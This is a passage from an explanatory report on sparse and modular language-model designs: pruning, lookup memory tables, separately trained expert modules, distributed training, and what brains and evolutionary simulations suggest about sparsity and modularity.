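where S is the share of parameters set to zero, N is the number that remain, D is the amount of training data, and the other letters are fitted constants. Sparsity changes only the factor in front of the model-size term. A pruned model therefore matches a dense model that is larger by a fixed factor, whatever the model's size or the amount of text. The factor for language models was 1.59 with half the parameters removed, 2.16 with three quarters removed and 2.63 with seven eighths removed.

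These factors compare the sizes of finished models. A pruned model takes more compute to train than its final size suggests, because it starts out much larger. Frantar and colleagues also give a formula for this compute, which can be used to calculate compute multipliers. In the table, sizes and training compute are relative to a dense model trained on the same text, with as many parameters as remain in the pruned model.

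| Share removed | Size of equally good dense model | Training compute if chips skip zeros | Training compute if they don't | Compute multiplier (skipping / not skipping) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.59 | 1.38 | 2 | 1.16 / 0.80 |
| 75% | 2.16 | 2.13 | 4 | 1.02 / 0.54 |
| 87.5% | 2.63 | 3.63 | 8 | 0.73 / 0.33 |

Pruning saves at most about 14% of the training compute, even on chips that skip every zero. On chips that can't skip zeros, it increases the compute needed. It can still be worthwhile for a developer who wants the best possible model of a given final size and is willing to train it for a long time. According to the formula, removing half the connections of a language model becomes worthwhile once training is about three times as long as would be compute-optimal for a dense model, or about 70 times as long if the chips can't skip zeros.

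In *The Journey Matters*, Jin, Humayun and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with larger models. They tested over 80 combinations of pruning schedule, sparsity and training length, and found that the final loss depends on the average number of parameters during training. For example, a model pruned from 400 million parameters to 100 million may average around 200 million, and it ends up about as good as a dense model with 200 million throughout. Both take the same compute to train, but the pruned model is half the size at the end and could take less compute to run. Jin and colleagues calculated the saving in training compute but didn't achieve it in practice, because their software still did the arithmetic for the removed parameters.

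### Why scattered zeros don't speed up chips

AI chips are fast because they multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. A zero in a block takes as much time as any other number. To skip zeros, software has to store the positions of the remaining numbers, fetch those numbers from irregular places in memory, and usually do without the chip's fastest circuits. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) argues that even specially designed chips would process scattered connections less efficiently than dense ones, because the extra wiring needed to route each number takes up space that could hold arithmetic circuits.

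Computation is easier to speed up when the zeros follow a regular pattern. Some Nvidia chips support a pattern in which at least two of every four neighbouring parameters are zero, which can at most double the speed of the arithmetic. Frantar and colleagues found that models with this pattern did about as well as models with half their connections removed in no fixed pattern. But when they allowed only one non-zero parameter in four, the equivalent dense size was 1.62, compared with 2.16 at the same sparsity with no fixed pattern. The restriction removed nearly all the benefit of going beyond 50% sparsity.

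Larger blocks of zeros increase speed further, as *Learning Structured Sparsity for Large Models* (2026) found in a test on one layer of a small Llama model. In the rewritten layer, 5% of the parameters were non-zero, and there was also a compressed dense part, so the layer needed about a quarter of the original arithmetic. With scattered non-zero parameters, the overhead was prohibitive. The layer ran 1.49 times as fast as the dense version with blocks of 16 by 16, and 2.33 times as fast with blocks of 64 by 64. The test used random patterns, so it measured speed but not how well a model with such large blocks of zeros would work.

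Better software may narrow the gap. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) presents code that exploits scattered zeros on Nvidia chips in training and use, and reports substantial speedups. But a review, *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025), found that support for scattered zeros in common tools was still limited. MoE models avoid this problem because each expert is a dense block that chips can process at full speed.

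### A table of phrases

Language models use computation to recognise fixed phrases. In one example from earlier research, a model took six layers to identify "Diana, Princess of Wales". The first layers represented only "Wales" as a country, and the next layers represented a royal title.

In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) added a lookup memory called Engram to DeepSeek's MoE design. At two of the model's layers, Engram takes the last two and the last three tokens of the text so far. Fixed formulas turn each group into eight row numbers, and Engram reads those rows from large tables learned during training. Different phrases sometimes share a row, but they rarely share all eight. The model then multiplies the retrieved values by a number between 0 and 1, which is low when they don't fit the context. Bigger tables hold more phrases but need no more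 arithmetic per token, because Engram still reads the same number of rows.

Cheng and colleagues compared the table with experts by moving some of the idle parameters from experts to the table, while keeping the training compute, total parameters and active parameters fixed. The loss was lowest when the table held 20% to 25% of the idle parameters. At 6 × 10^20 FLOP, this split reduced the loss from 1.725 to 1.711. With much larger tables the loss rose again, because a table can't replace computation that depends on context.

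They then trained four larger models on 262 billion tokens, each with 3.8 billion active parameters. In the third model, the table replaced 17 of the 72 routed experts in each layer.

| | Dense | MoE | MoE with table | MoE with larger table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 4.1 billion | 26.7 billion | 26.7 billion | 39.5 billion |
| Parameters in table | 0 | 0 | 5.7 billion | 18.5 billion |
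| Loss | 1.768 | 1.634 | 1.622 | 1.610 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 33.0 | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| Reasoning (BBH) | 42.8 | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 35.5 | 58.4 | 60.6 | 62.6 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 26.8 | 37.8 | 40.8 | 38.4 |

The model with the smaller table reached the MoE model's final loss after 46,000 training steps instead of 50,000, a compute multiplier of about 1.09. This may slightly understate the saving, because developers usually reduce the learning rate near the end of training, which lowers the loss further.

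Surprisingly, reasoning scores improved more than trivia scores. Cheng and colleagues think this is because the table frees the early layers from recognising phrases and leaves more layers for harder work. In support, they found that the fifth layer of the model with a table resembled roughly the twelfth layer of the MoE model. When they switched the table off after training, the model kept only 29% of its trivia score but 81% to 93% of its reading comprehension scores.

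The table can also use cheaper memory than experts need. A router can't pick experts until it has processed the token, but the row numbers depend only on the text, so the computer can fetch the rows early from cheap main memory. Cheng and colleagues put a table with 100 billion parameters there, which slowed the model by at most 2.8%. They tested dense models so that traffic between experts wouldn't affect the results.

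All these results come from one company and fairly small models. DeepSeek doesn't list Engram among the main upgrades in V4, so it is unclear how well the method works at the largest scale.

### Do the gains multiply?

If one change halves the compute a model needs and another cuts it to a third, the two together may not cut it to a sixth. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this for older innovations in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They took a small modern language model, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute it needed. They also measured the gain from replacing LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, with the attention-based design of current models. Multiplying the separate gains gave a 21.7-fold advantage for the modern model over the LSTM, but the measured advantage was 7.9-fold.

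Four changes made after the switch to attention had a predicted gain of 3.55-fold but a measured gain of 1.33-fold. The size of this gap depends on the method, since using individual training curves instead of fitted trends would have given 2.7-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare the effect to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would probably run worse than it did in a Model T. Swapping out one component at a time therefore exaggerates how much each contributes.

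The experiments used models with only a few million parameters and didn't test experts, sparse attention, pruning or lookup tables. The ratio of 7.9 to 21.7 is still a reason not to multiply separate gains together, but it isn't a suitable correction factor for these designs.

Experts and sparse attention together can reduce arithmetic by more than the product of their separate reductions, because they act on different parts of the work. Suppose a dense model has the same attention as the invented MoE model above but needs seven times as many active parameters to match it. At a million tokens, experts alone would reduce the arithmetic only 1.3-fold, since attention takes up most of it. Sparse attention alone would reduce it 3.3-fold. Both together would reduce it 13-fold, compared with a product of 4.3. At a thousand tokens, sparse attention would add nothing to the reduction from experts.

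The experiments suggest that lookup tables provide much of the same benefit as experts. In a smaller MoE model, adding a table with 1.6 billion parameters without removing any experts lowered the loss by 0.04. When Cheng and colleagues kept the total size fixed, the loss fell by only 0.012 to 0.014. The models differed in size and training, so the comparison is rough, but much of a table's benefit seems to come from extra storage, which more experts could also provide.

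Frantar and colleagues expected pruning and experts to add to each other's gains but didn't test the combination. It may help less than they expected, because pruning helps most when a model has far more training text than is compute-optimal, and each expert in an MoE model learns from only a small share of the text.

*Kimi K3* reports a combined 2.5-fold gain from the model's changes, which already accounts for any overlap between their effects. Multiplying that figure by a separate estimate for one of the changes would count some of the gain twice.

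## Do separately trained modules speed up development?

Separately trained modules reduce the compute needed for some updates, but no published experiment shows that they speed up the overall development of large models. At equal compute, models assembled from such modules have scored about as well as jointly trained ones. However, the modules in those experiments all started as copies of one model, and training that model had already used most of the compute. The modules were also small, with around 7 billion parameters each. Closed laboratories rarely publish whether they build models this way.

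### Four premises

Modularity is common in hardware. A computer's owner can install a faster graphics card without changing the processor because both follow the same connection standard. *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence* (Salatiello, 2026) lists six operations that Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark identified in modular engineering. Engineers can split a problem into parts, substitute a better part, add one, remove one, reuse one in another system, or write better design rules around the parts they have.

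For language models, the argument that modularity speeds up development has four premises:

1. Developers can divide a model into parts that each do a recognisable job.
2. They can train the parts separately and join them, without needing much more compute than joint training would.
3. They can later replace one part without retraining or damaging the others.
4. Progress is faster when more people and machines work on different parts at the same time.

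### What ordinary experts respond to

An MoE model already consists of parts, so the easiest way to get modules would be to use its experts. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, tested this idea on an ordinary MoE model with 128 experts per layer. They recorded the router's outputs for the first 100 tokens of 12,000 documents, then sorted the tokens into 32 groups with similar outputs. The groups corresponded to kinds of words, such as prepositions, proper names, definite articles and verbs like "is". Tokens from a single document were scattered over many groups.

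An AI system wrote the descriptions of these groups, but a second test didn't depend on them. Wang and colleagues took 20 million web documents already labeled with one of 24 subjects and compared how much the documents in each subject used each expert. In the ordinary model, most pairs of subjects scored above 0.6 on a scale where 1 means they used the experts in identical proportions.

This makes it hard to cut out a useful subset of experts. A mathematics problem contains prepositions, names and punctuation as well as numbers, so it uses most of the experts at some point. When Wang and colleagues kept only the quarter of experts used most for a subject, the ordinary model lost about 10 percentage points on exam questions in that subject. With an eighth of the experts, it lost about 15. The full model scored only 42.4% on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice exam, so a loss of 15 points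 would leave it barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

A more elaborate method of choosing which experts to keep helped only when many were kept. Training the subsets further didn't close the gap. So the experts in ordinary MoE models do not meet the first premise.

### EMO: one pool of experts per document

Wang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI and UC Berkeley designed EMO to produce separable groups of experts. EMO has 14 billion parameters, of which 1 billion are active, and they trained it on a trillion tokens. Each layer has 127 routed experts and one shared expert, with eight active per token.

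EMO's training doesn't need subject labels because it relies on each document usually staying on one subject. For a document about heart disease, the router scores all the experts for every token, averages the scores over the document, and keeps a pool of, say, the top 32. It then chooses each token's experts from that pool. Another medical article will probably get a similar pool, so those experts are trained together on medical text.

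This conflicts with the usual penalty for uneven load. When developers calculate the penalty over a small batch of documents, it pushes each document's tokens towards many experts. Wang and colleagues solved this by measuring the balance over a much larger set of documents. They also picked a new pool size at random for each document. In a smaller test with the pool size fixed at 32, the model scored 36.6% on MMLU with 32 experts and 33.6% with all of them. Random pool sizes raised the scores to 37.0% with 32 experts and 38.1% with all of them.

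The table shows how the finished model did when Wang and colleagues kept only the most relevant experts for each subject, without further training. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU.

| Experts kept per layer | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 (all) | 42.8 | 18.5 | 12.0 |
| 64 | 42.5 | 18.2 | 11.0 |
| 32 | 41.4 | 17.6 | 11.7 |
| 16 | 39.9 | 16.6 | 12.2 |
| 8 | 36.1 | 14.7 | 6.9 |

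With 32 experts, the model shrinks from 14 billion to roughly 4 billion parameters and loses about one point on MMLU. The loss is slightly more significant when compared with guessing, which scores 25%. The full model scores 17.8 points above that, so the 32-expert version loses 8% of its advantage over guessing, and the 8-expert version loses 38%.

The groups of experts now corresponded to subjects such as health, US politics, and film and music reviews. But the subsets worked only for specific subjects, and on MMLU's "other" category, which mixes leftover topics, they did worse than small models trained from scratch.

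Modularity may also make training less efficient. Wang and colleagues describe the full EMO as matching an ordinary MoE model with the same architecture, text and compute, but it scored lower on four of the five groups of tests, averaging 38.9 compared with 39.8. The ordinary model's average had risen by 5.9 points when its training text grew from 130 billion tokens to a trillion. If scores rise steadily with the logarithm of the amount of text, the ordinary model would have reached EMO's average with about 700 billion tokens. By this estimate, modularity wastes nearly 30% of the training compute. Each model was trained only once, so the true loss could be quite different, or even zero.

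Developers may be able to add this structure to an existing model. Wang and colleagues also took an ordinary MoE model already trained on a trillion tokens and applied the document rule only during a final 50 billion. With 32 experts, it scored 38.8% on MMLU, between the scores of the ordinary model and EMO.

EMO is good evidence that a model can have separable parts. But its developers trained all the parts together in one run, so it doesn't test whether separate teams could have made them.

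### Joining modules trained apart

Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024), in *Branch-Train-MiX*, did train the parts separately. They made three copies of Llama 2, a dense Meta model with 7 billion parameters, and trained one on mathematics, one on code and one on Wikipedia, with no exchange of information between them. They then built an MoE model whose four experts were the feed-forward networks of the three copies and the original. They averaged the attention parameters and all other remaining parameters of the separate models. Finally, they trained the combined model on 80 billion tokens of mixed text so that a new router could learn which two experts to use for each token.

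This last stage took 23% of the compute and required access to everyone's data. It mostly adjusted the router and the averaged parts. In a shorter test, freezing the experts during this stage barely changed the average score.

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) removes the need to pool data, which matters because hospitals or publishers may be willing to share a trained module but not their documents. Each data owner starts with the same public model and adds a second expert, which begins as a copy of the public expert. The owner then trains only the new expert and its row of router parameters, keeping the public expert and the attention fixed. The developers combine the modules by putting all the experts side by side and stacking their router rows.

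Each new expert is trained to work with the same fixed public model, which makes the experts more likely to work with one another. Without this step, the combined model averaged 38.8, barely above the public model's 36.9. With it, the average was 46.7, and then briefly tuning the router on public text raised it to 47.8.

Both studies compared their method with an MoE model that started from the same dense model but trained all its experts together. The rows below use different tests, so scores are comparable only within a row.

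| Method | Trained apart | Trained together, equal compute | Trained together, same text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch-Train-MiX | 47.9 | 47.3 | 46.3 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 | 46.3 | 51.5 |

At equal compute, separate training did slightly better in both studies, though Shi and colleagues used only 100 questions per subtask for this comparison. Their jointly trained model did much better when it was trained on the same text as the modules, but that took twice the compute.

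Part of the separate copies' lead comes from the choice of joint model for comparison. In a separate copy, each token passes through one feed-forward network. In the joint version of Branch-Train-MiX, each token passes through two experts of that same size, so the model uses 11.1 billion parameters per token instead of 6.7 billion. With about the same compute, it trained on only 252 billion tokens, compared with 533 billion in total for the separate copies and the final joint stage. A joint model with many small experts, like those that Tian and colleagues tested, would not have this disadvantage, but neither study compared its modules with such a model.

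The finished models also lose much of the computation that sparsity usually saves. FlexOlmo's largest version uses 20 billion of its 37 billion parameters for each token, or 54%, compared with 3.7% for Kimi K3. In another test, Shi and colleagues added two experts to a stronger public model. The result scored 52.8, compared with 49.8 for a dense model trained with the same amount of compute, but it needed 2.5 times as much arithmetic to run.

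Little of the training in that test was modular. The public model had already trained on 4 trillion tokens, and the remaining stages added 150 billion, less than 4% of the total. In Branch-Train-MiX, the later stages made up about a fifth of all training tokens. Separate training therefore can't yet save much of the compute needed to train a new model, though it can save a lot when developers extend an existing one.

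### Replacing one part

Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, tested this later stage of development. They started with a finished 7-billion-parameter chat model and separately trained four new experts for it, in mathematics, code, tool use and safety. The training for mathematics and code included reinforcement learning. They then merged the experts with the original model and trained only the router, on 5% of the instruction data.

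Separately trained modules can save the most training when updates are frequent and small. Suppose a company adds ten subjects one at a time and each time retrains a single model on every subject so far. That takes 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 rounds of subject training, while training a separate expert for each subject takes 10. If the company added all ten subjects in a single release, joint training would also take 10 rounds.

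The table compares the result with a dense model that Morrison and colleagues retrained on all the data, including the large specialised datasets used before instruction training.

| Tests | Original model | Separate experts | Full retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.6 | 56.2 | 55.9 |
| Code | 11.8 | 49.9 | 59.6 |
| Tool use | 25.3 | 45.6 | 45.9 |
| Safety | 51.3 | 94.0 | 90.4 |
| Knowledge | 28.5 | 28.4 | 27.0 |
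| Reasoning | 29.8 | 30.8 | 31.8 |
| Chat | 48.9 | 38.7 | 43.2 |
| Average | 31.3 | 49.1 | 50.5 |

The separately trained experts performed almost as well as full retraining on average, but much worse on code. The comparison favours them in one respect, because the combined model has five experts and the retrained one is an ordinary dense model.

Morrison and colleagues claim that their method updates experts without degrading existing domains, which is roughly true of the new experts. Adding tool use and safety changed the mathematics score from 58.5 to 56.2 and the code score from 48.1 to 49.9. But the original model's chat score fell by ten points, nearly all of it when the researchers added the mathematics and code experts. Full retraining lowered it by about half as much. The chat score fell even though the original expert's parameters were still in the model, unchanged, so protecting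 a module's parameters doesn't guarantee that the whole system keeps that module's skill.

One possible reason is that the modules were not fully separate. Morrison and colleagues found that freezing everything except the expert, as in FlexOlmo, made the experts much worse at this stage, because the model has to learn new behaviour as well as new facts. So they let reinforcement learning change the attention layers too, then averaged the resulting versions. Averaging did little harm to the specialised skills with four experts, but it may do more with forty or after longer training.

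Wang and colleagues briefly tried replacing experts in EMO. They took out 32, trained them further and put them back in place of the old versions. The full model improved, but less than the 32 experts had on their own.

### Training across distant sites

Modules could also let distant data centres share the training of one model. In an ordinary training run, all the chips must exchange updates after every step, which requires fast links between them. *DiPaCo* (2024) describes a model made of small modules. Each text follows a "path", a sequence of modules that can process it without the rest of the model. A handful of closely linked chips can train one path. A model with paths of 150 million parameters predicted text as well as a dense model with 1.3 billion, after 45% less training time. Training was faster because separate groups of chips can train different paths at once, not because it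 used less compute. The result also comes from a very small model.

In a related method, DiLoCo, each site trains a full copy of the model on its own share of the text for a number of steps, then sends the changes in its parameters to a central program. The program averages these changes, updates the shared model and sends it back. If the sites synchronise every 100 steps instead of every step, they send about a hundredth as much data. According to *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025), models trained this way with up to eight copies predict text as well as ordinarily trained ones, but few studies have tested the skills of DiLoCo models after fine-tuning.

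In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a team from Google DeepMind and Google Research changed the method so that no site has to wait for the others. Once a minimum number of sites have sent their updates, the central program merges whatever has arrived, giving more weight to sites that have processed more text. The team found that the resulting models, both dense and MoE, did about as well as ordinarily trained ones, including after later training stages. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter model trained this way in four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Even the fastest link had about an eightieth of the bandwidth that a single chip had to other machines in the Amazon cluster described earlier.

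The Google team also simulated hardware failures. If each chip fails once a year, a cluster of 2.4 million chips has a failure every 13 seconds. Splitting the chips into 16 independent groups, instead of keeping them all in one, raised the share of time the cluster did useful work from 40% to 86%. With 150,000 chips, the share rose only from 88% to 99%.

DiLoCo therefore provides much of the hardware benefit expected of modules, apparently with little loss of quality. But it produces a single model with no separable parts, so it doesn't help a team that wants to improve only the model's coding or only its medical knowledge.

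### "The Bitter Lesson"

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that general methods that use growing computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In speech recognition, statistical methods that learned from data overtook programs based on what researchers knew about words and the human vocal tract.

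Dividing a model into modules for mathematics, code and news also builds in human knowledge, because someone has to decide where one subject ends and the next begins. Wang and colleagues object to such divisions because subject labels are often ambiguous and hard to get for trillions of tokens, and because a fixed list of subjects may not suit later uses.

The experiments give this objection some support. In Branch-Train-MiX, the router sent school mathematics problems mostly to the code expert and the original model, and relied more on the mathematics expert for harder problems. The researchers' labels didn't match the division of labour that worked best. A jointly trained model given the same text as FlexOlmo also scored far higher on code, 27.0 compared with 17.3, although it used twice the compute.

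Salatiello defends specialised modules with the No Free Lunch theorem, but the theorem doesn't imply that several specialised networks would do better than one. It implies that no learning method is best for every possible problem, but it averages over all conceivable problems, most of which have no pattern to learn. Real texts on law, medicine and programming share a lot, including grammar and logic, and a single network can learn these once and use them in all three fields.

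A better reply is that modules don't have to be designed by hand. EMO learns its own groups of experts, and more compute and text could improve the grouping. People still chose the rule that each document should use one pool of experts, but that rule assumes much less than a list of subjects does.

This reply works for modular models in general, but it weakens the argument for faster development. EMO's groups emerge only because one training run covers all the text. Teams that want to work separately from the start have to agree on a division beforehand, which is the step Sutton's argument is against. A compromise would be to find the modules through joint training and then assign them to separate teams. So far, the only direct evidence for this is EMO's brief test with 32 replaced experts.

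### How much research can run in parallel?

Even if developers could divide a model perfectly, they might not be able to divide the research. Phil Trammell, an economist at the research organisation Epoch AI, examines this problem in the report *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (July 2026). He points out that two factories make twice as many goods as one, but two research teams that discover the same algorithm have achieved no more than one team. Additional researchers help only if they can work on different useful problems and combine their results.

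Standard economic models assume that more research effort always speeds up progress. Trammell adds a ceiling on the speed of progress, which depends on the tools available for dividing, coordinating and recombining work. In AI research, the ceiling exists mainly because some steps have to wait for the results of earlier ones, as in a training run, and because researchers have to avoid duplicating one another's work.

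The ceiling matters most if AI systems take over AI research, because the research workforce could then grow very quickly. If the tools for parallel work improve as fast as the research effort grows, progress can accelerate as much as in the standard models, and if they improve more slowly, it accelerates less. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the rate of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

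Trammell doesn't discuss modular models, but they could be one of these tools. A team of people or AI agents could improve one module while others work on different ones, and the router would combine the results in a standard way. Separate modules would also require less coordination over training data. According to Morrison and colleagues, developers who retrain on everything have to keep adjusting how much text from each subject they include, which is slow and expensive.

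Modules would do less to speed up steps that have to happen in order. As an invented example, suppose a new model takes a year, with six months to train the shared base, four months to add specialised skills one after another, and two months to combine and test everything. If four teams add the skills at the same time, the four months become one and the project takes nine months, so new versions arrive a third more often. Even if the specialised work took no time, the project would still take eight months.

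Much research also isn't specific to any one module. A better training algorithm or a faster chip improves the whole model, and companies can already divide such work between teams when they build a single dense model. Trammell thinks a shortage of research effort has usually limited progress more than the difficulty of working in parallel. If so, modular models would have done little to speed up past progress, but could do more if automated researchers become plentiful. Moving from one team to four would still be a one-time gain, unless developers keep finding useful ways to divide models further.

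## What do biological brains show about sparsity and modularity?

The human brain is both sparse and modular, and some researchers take this as a sign that AI should be too. Brains prove that a very sparse network can be intelligent, but they are weak evidence that sparse AI models will gain more and more on dense ones as training runs grow. Brains have to save energy and space, so they may have become sparse for reasons that matter less for computers, and there is no dense brain to compare them with.

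### How many neurons can fire at once?

Neurons signal with spikes, brief electrical pulses that travel along a fibre to synapses, the contact points with other neurons. During a spike, charged particles flow through the cell's membrane. The cell then has to pump them back using ATP, the molecule that fuels most work in cells.

Attwell and Laughlin (2001), in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, added up the energy used for signalling in rodents. They estimated that spikes account for 47% of it, the effects of spikes on receiving neurons for another 34%, and keeping neurons ready to fire for only 13%. Because activity uses so much energy, they predicted that the brain spreads each piece of information over many neurons but has at most 15% of them active at a time.

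Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, applied their analysis to the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, and got a much lower figure. The cortex burns enough glucose to make about 3.4 × 10^21 molecules of ATP per minute. Half of that powers the pumps, and most of this half goes to keeping silent cells ready. About 3.9 × 10^20 molecules per minute remain for pumping after spikes, and each spike needs 2.2 × 10^9 of them. With 19 billion neurons, the average rate is

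3.9 × 10^20 / (60 · 2.2 × 10^9 · 1.9 × 10^10) = 0.16 spikes per neuron per second

A neuron fires much faster when it is signaling. Lennie counts ten spikes in a fifth of a second, or 50 per second, as a strong signal. The energy supply can support that rate in one neuron out of 312, provided the others are silent.

This estimate is uncertain. When Lennie set the most doubtful numbers to values that lower the energy used per spike, the average rose to 0.94 spikes per second, or one strongly active neuron in 53. In a later energy budget for rodents, cited in *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks*, spikes use only about 20% of the energy and their effects on receiving neurons use 50%. If human spikes use less energy by the same proportion, Lennie's average rises only to about 0.22 spikes per second, because more than half the energy he calculated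 for a spike was used in the receiving neurons.

Other estimates are higher. *Exploiting neuro-inspired dynamic sparsity for energy-efficient intelligent perception* puts the average for cortical neurons at about one spike per second, which would allow one neuron in 50 to be strongly active. Lennie suspects that recordings overrepresent neurons that fire spontaneously, because electrodes find them easily. Under any of these estimates, most of the cortex could not be strongly active at the same time.

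Lennie calculated that cortical neurons firing at an average of 100 spikes per second would raise the cortex's energy use 79-fold. The brain's total energy use hardly changes with mental effort, so when some regions use more energy, others must use less. If 3% of the neurons in active regions fire strongly, less than a tenth of the cortex can be active at once. Lennie suggests that this limit is one reason people need selective attention.

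These percentages look similar to the 1.8% of routed experts that Kimi K3 uses for each token, but the units are very different. One of K3's experts has 33 million parameters and takes in thousands of numbers, while a neuron sends out a single train of spikes. The cortex's connections are also permanently sparse, like those of a pruned network. By Lennie's figures, a neuron makes about 17,500 synapses, so it can connect directly to at most one in a million of the cortex's other neurons.

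### Measuring modules

Sparse connections don't have to form modules, since they could be spread evenly over the network. Researchers measure modularity with a score called Q. It compares the share of links that lie inside modules with the share one would expect if every node kept its number of links but had random partners. The formula is

Q = Σ [l / L − (d / 2L)²]

where the sum runs over all modules, L is the number of links in the network, l is the number inside the module, and d is the total number of link ends attached to the module's nodes. A program tries many ways of dividing the network and reports the highest score it finds.

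Suppose a network has eight nodes in two groups of four, with all six possible links inside each group and one link between the groups. L is then 13, and each group has an l of 6 and a d of 13. Each group contributes 6/13 − (13/26)² = 0.21, so Q is 0.42. Without the link between the groups, Q would be 0.5. Random networks also usually score above zero, because the program picks the division with the highest score, so a score means little unless it is compared with that of a random network of the same size.

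To apply this to brains, researchers divide them into regions and map the links between those regions. In functional imaging, they count two regions as linked if their activity rises and falls together. In wiring studies, they trace the physical fibres. According to Salatiello, such analyses often find densely linked modules, a few long-range shortcuts, and hubs that connect one module to another. In the motor system, for example, modules in the spinal cord store reusable patterns of muscle activity, while others in the cerebellum estimate the state of the body. Wiring studies also suggest that nervous systems keep the total length of their connections short.

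Brain imaging gives only a coarse picture. Scans commonly have a resolution of 3 millimetres, and a cube of cortex that wide contains about a million neurons at the density Lennie gives. Two regions can also be active together without a direct link, because both receive signals from a third. So there is good evidence for modules made of whole regions, but that evidence doesn't show how separable the circuits inside a region are.

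### Changing goals or costly wires?

Biologists disagree about why modules evolved. Modules make it easier for a species to adapt, but natural selection can't favour a trait just because it might help distant descendants.

Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon proposed in 2005 that modules evolve when goals keep changing but share the same sub-problems. They simulated the evolution of logic circuits and small neural networks through random mutation and selection. One task used eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right. The goal switched between reporting whether both halves contained an object and reporting whether either half did. A network with separate detectors for left and right adapts quickly after each switch because it only has to change how it combines their outputs. Switching goals produced modular networks, while a constant goal produced non-modular ones that adapted more slowly.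 Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues later reduced the problem to equations they could solve exactly and identified a mechanism that could explain the faster evolution (*An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, 2009).

Bacteria whose environments change more often tend to have more modular metabolic networks, which gives this account some support in nature. But it is unclear how many environments change in the way this account requires, or often enough. The effect also depends on the model. In *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, simulated gene networks with alternating goals didn't become more modular under any combination of settings, even when only half of the goal changed.

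Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, tested another explanation, which goes back to the neuroscientist Santiago Ramón y Cajal. Connections take material and energy, and long ones delay signals, so selection for fewer, shorter connections might produce modules as a side effect. They used the same eight-pixel task but kept the goal constant. In one condition, networks were selected for accuracy alone, while in the other, short connections also counted, but only in a quarter of the selection decisions. Each condition had 50 runs of 25,000 generations with 1,000 networks.

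| Median result, unless noted | Accuracy only | Accuracy and wiring cost |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity score Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Accuracy | 98% | 100% |
| Generations to adapt from "both" to "either" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "either" to "both" | 222.5 | 12 |

The last two rows come from a separate test, in which Clune and colleagues collected 50 perfectly accurate networks per condition and then changed the goal.

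Their search of the possible networks helps explain the result. Some non-modular networks are perfectly accurate, so selection for accuracy alone doesn't eliminate them. But the accurate networks with the shortest wiring are modular, so penalizing wiring length pushes evolution towards modules. Penalizing the number of connections instead of their length had a similar effect, but making mutations remove connections ten times as often as they added them did not. Changing goals and a wiring penalty are compatible explanations for modularity, and combining them produced the most modular networks.

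Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues found in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (2015) that a connection cost also leads to a hierarchy of modules, and that this hierarchy helps networks adapt even after accounting for modularity.

Penalizing connections may not help large AI models as it helped the eight-pixel networks. Those networks had at most 129 adjustable numbers and evolved by random mutation, which has trouble coordinating many changes. Training a language model adjusts all the relevant parameters together, so it may not need modules to find good solutions. Clune and colleagues also mention the common view that the best possible non-modular design usually beats the best possible modular one, and that modules help mainly by making good designs easier to find. EMO, the language model with separable groups of experts, scored slightly below an ordinary MoE model, which fits this view.

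The evidence from trained artificial networks is mixed. Robert Jacobs and Michael Jordan found in 1992 that a preference for short connections made such networks more modular, but Clune and colleagues note that a later study didn't get the same result with other learning algorithms. Salatiello cites more recent experiments in which the preference produced modular networks, some of which forgot less when they learned new tasks.

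### An MoE layer beside a brain

Salatiello defines a modular model as a set of modules, a routing function that selects which of them run, and an aggregation function that combines their outputs. An MoE layer fits this definition exactly but resembles a brain less closely.

K3's router selects 16 experts in every layer for each token, however easy or hard the token is. Neuroscientists haven't found a central router like this for the whole cortex. Neurons compete locally, and attention strengthens some signals and weakens others. Blood flow also shifts towards active regions, but this takes seconds. The share of active neurons in a region can vary with the task, unlike the number of experts K3 uses per token.

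Brain regions also have stable functions. The visual cortex is at the back of the head in almost everyone, and damage there affects sight far more than speech. The experts in an ordinary MoE model also keep their roles after training, but they specialize in kinds of words rather than subjects.

Many connections between brain regions run in both directions. A region that has recognised a face can influence the regions still processing its outline. In a typical language model, a token passes through the layers once, from first to last, so a late layer can affect an earlier one only through the tokens the model writes.

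Brains and mixture-of-experts models both use resources to communicate over distance. Developers can move an expert to a different chip without changing what it computes, and faster links make the same design cheaper to run. A brain, however, has to grow its long connections early in life and keep most of them in place.

The most important difference for modularity may be that brains learn while in use. Someone who takes up the piano has to learn it without forgetting how to drive, and separate modules could help protect old skills. The parameters of a language model usually stay fixed after release. Its developers can avoid much forgetting by mixing old and new material when they train the next version, so they have less need for modules than a brain does. That need would grow if developers wanted models to keep learning from their users.

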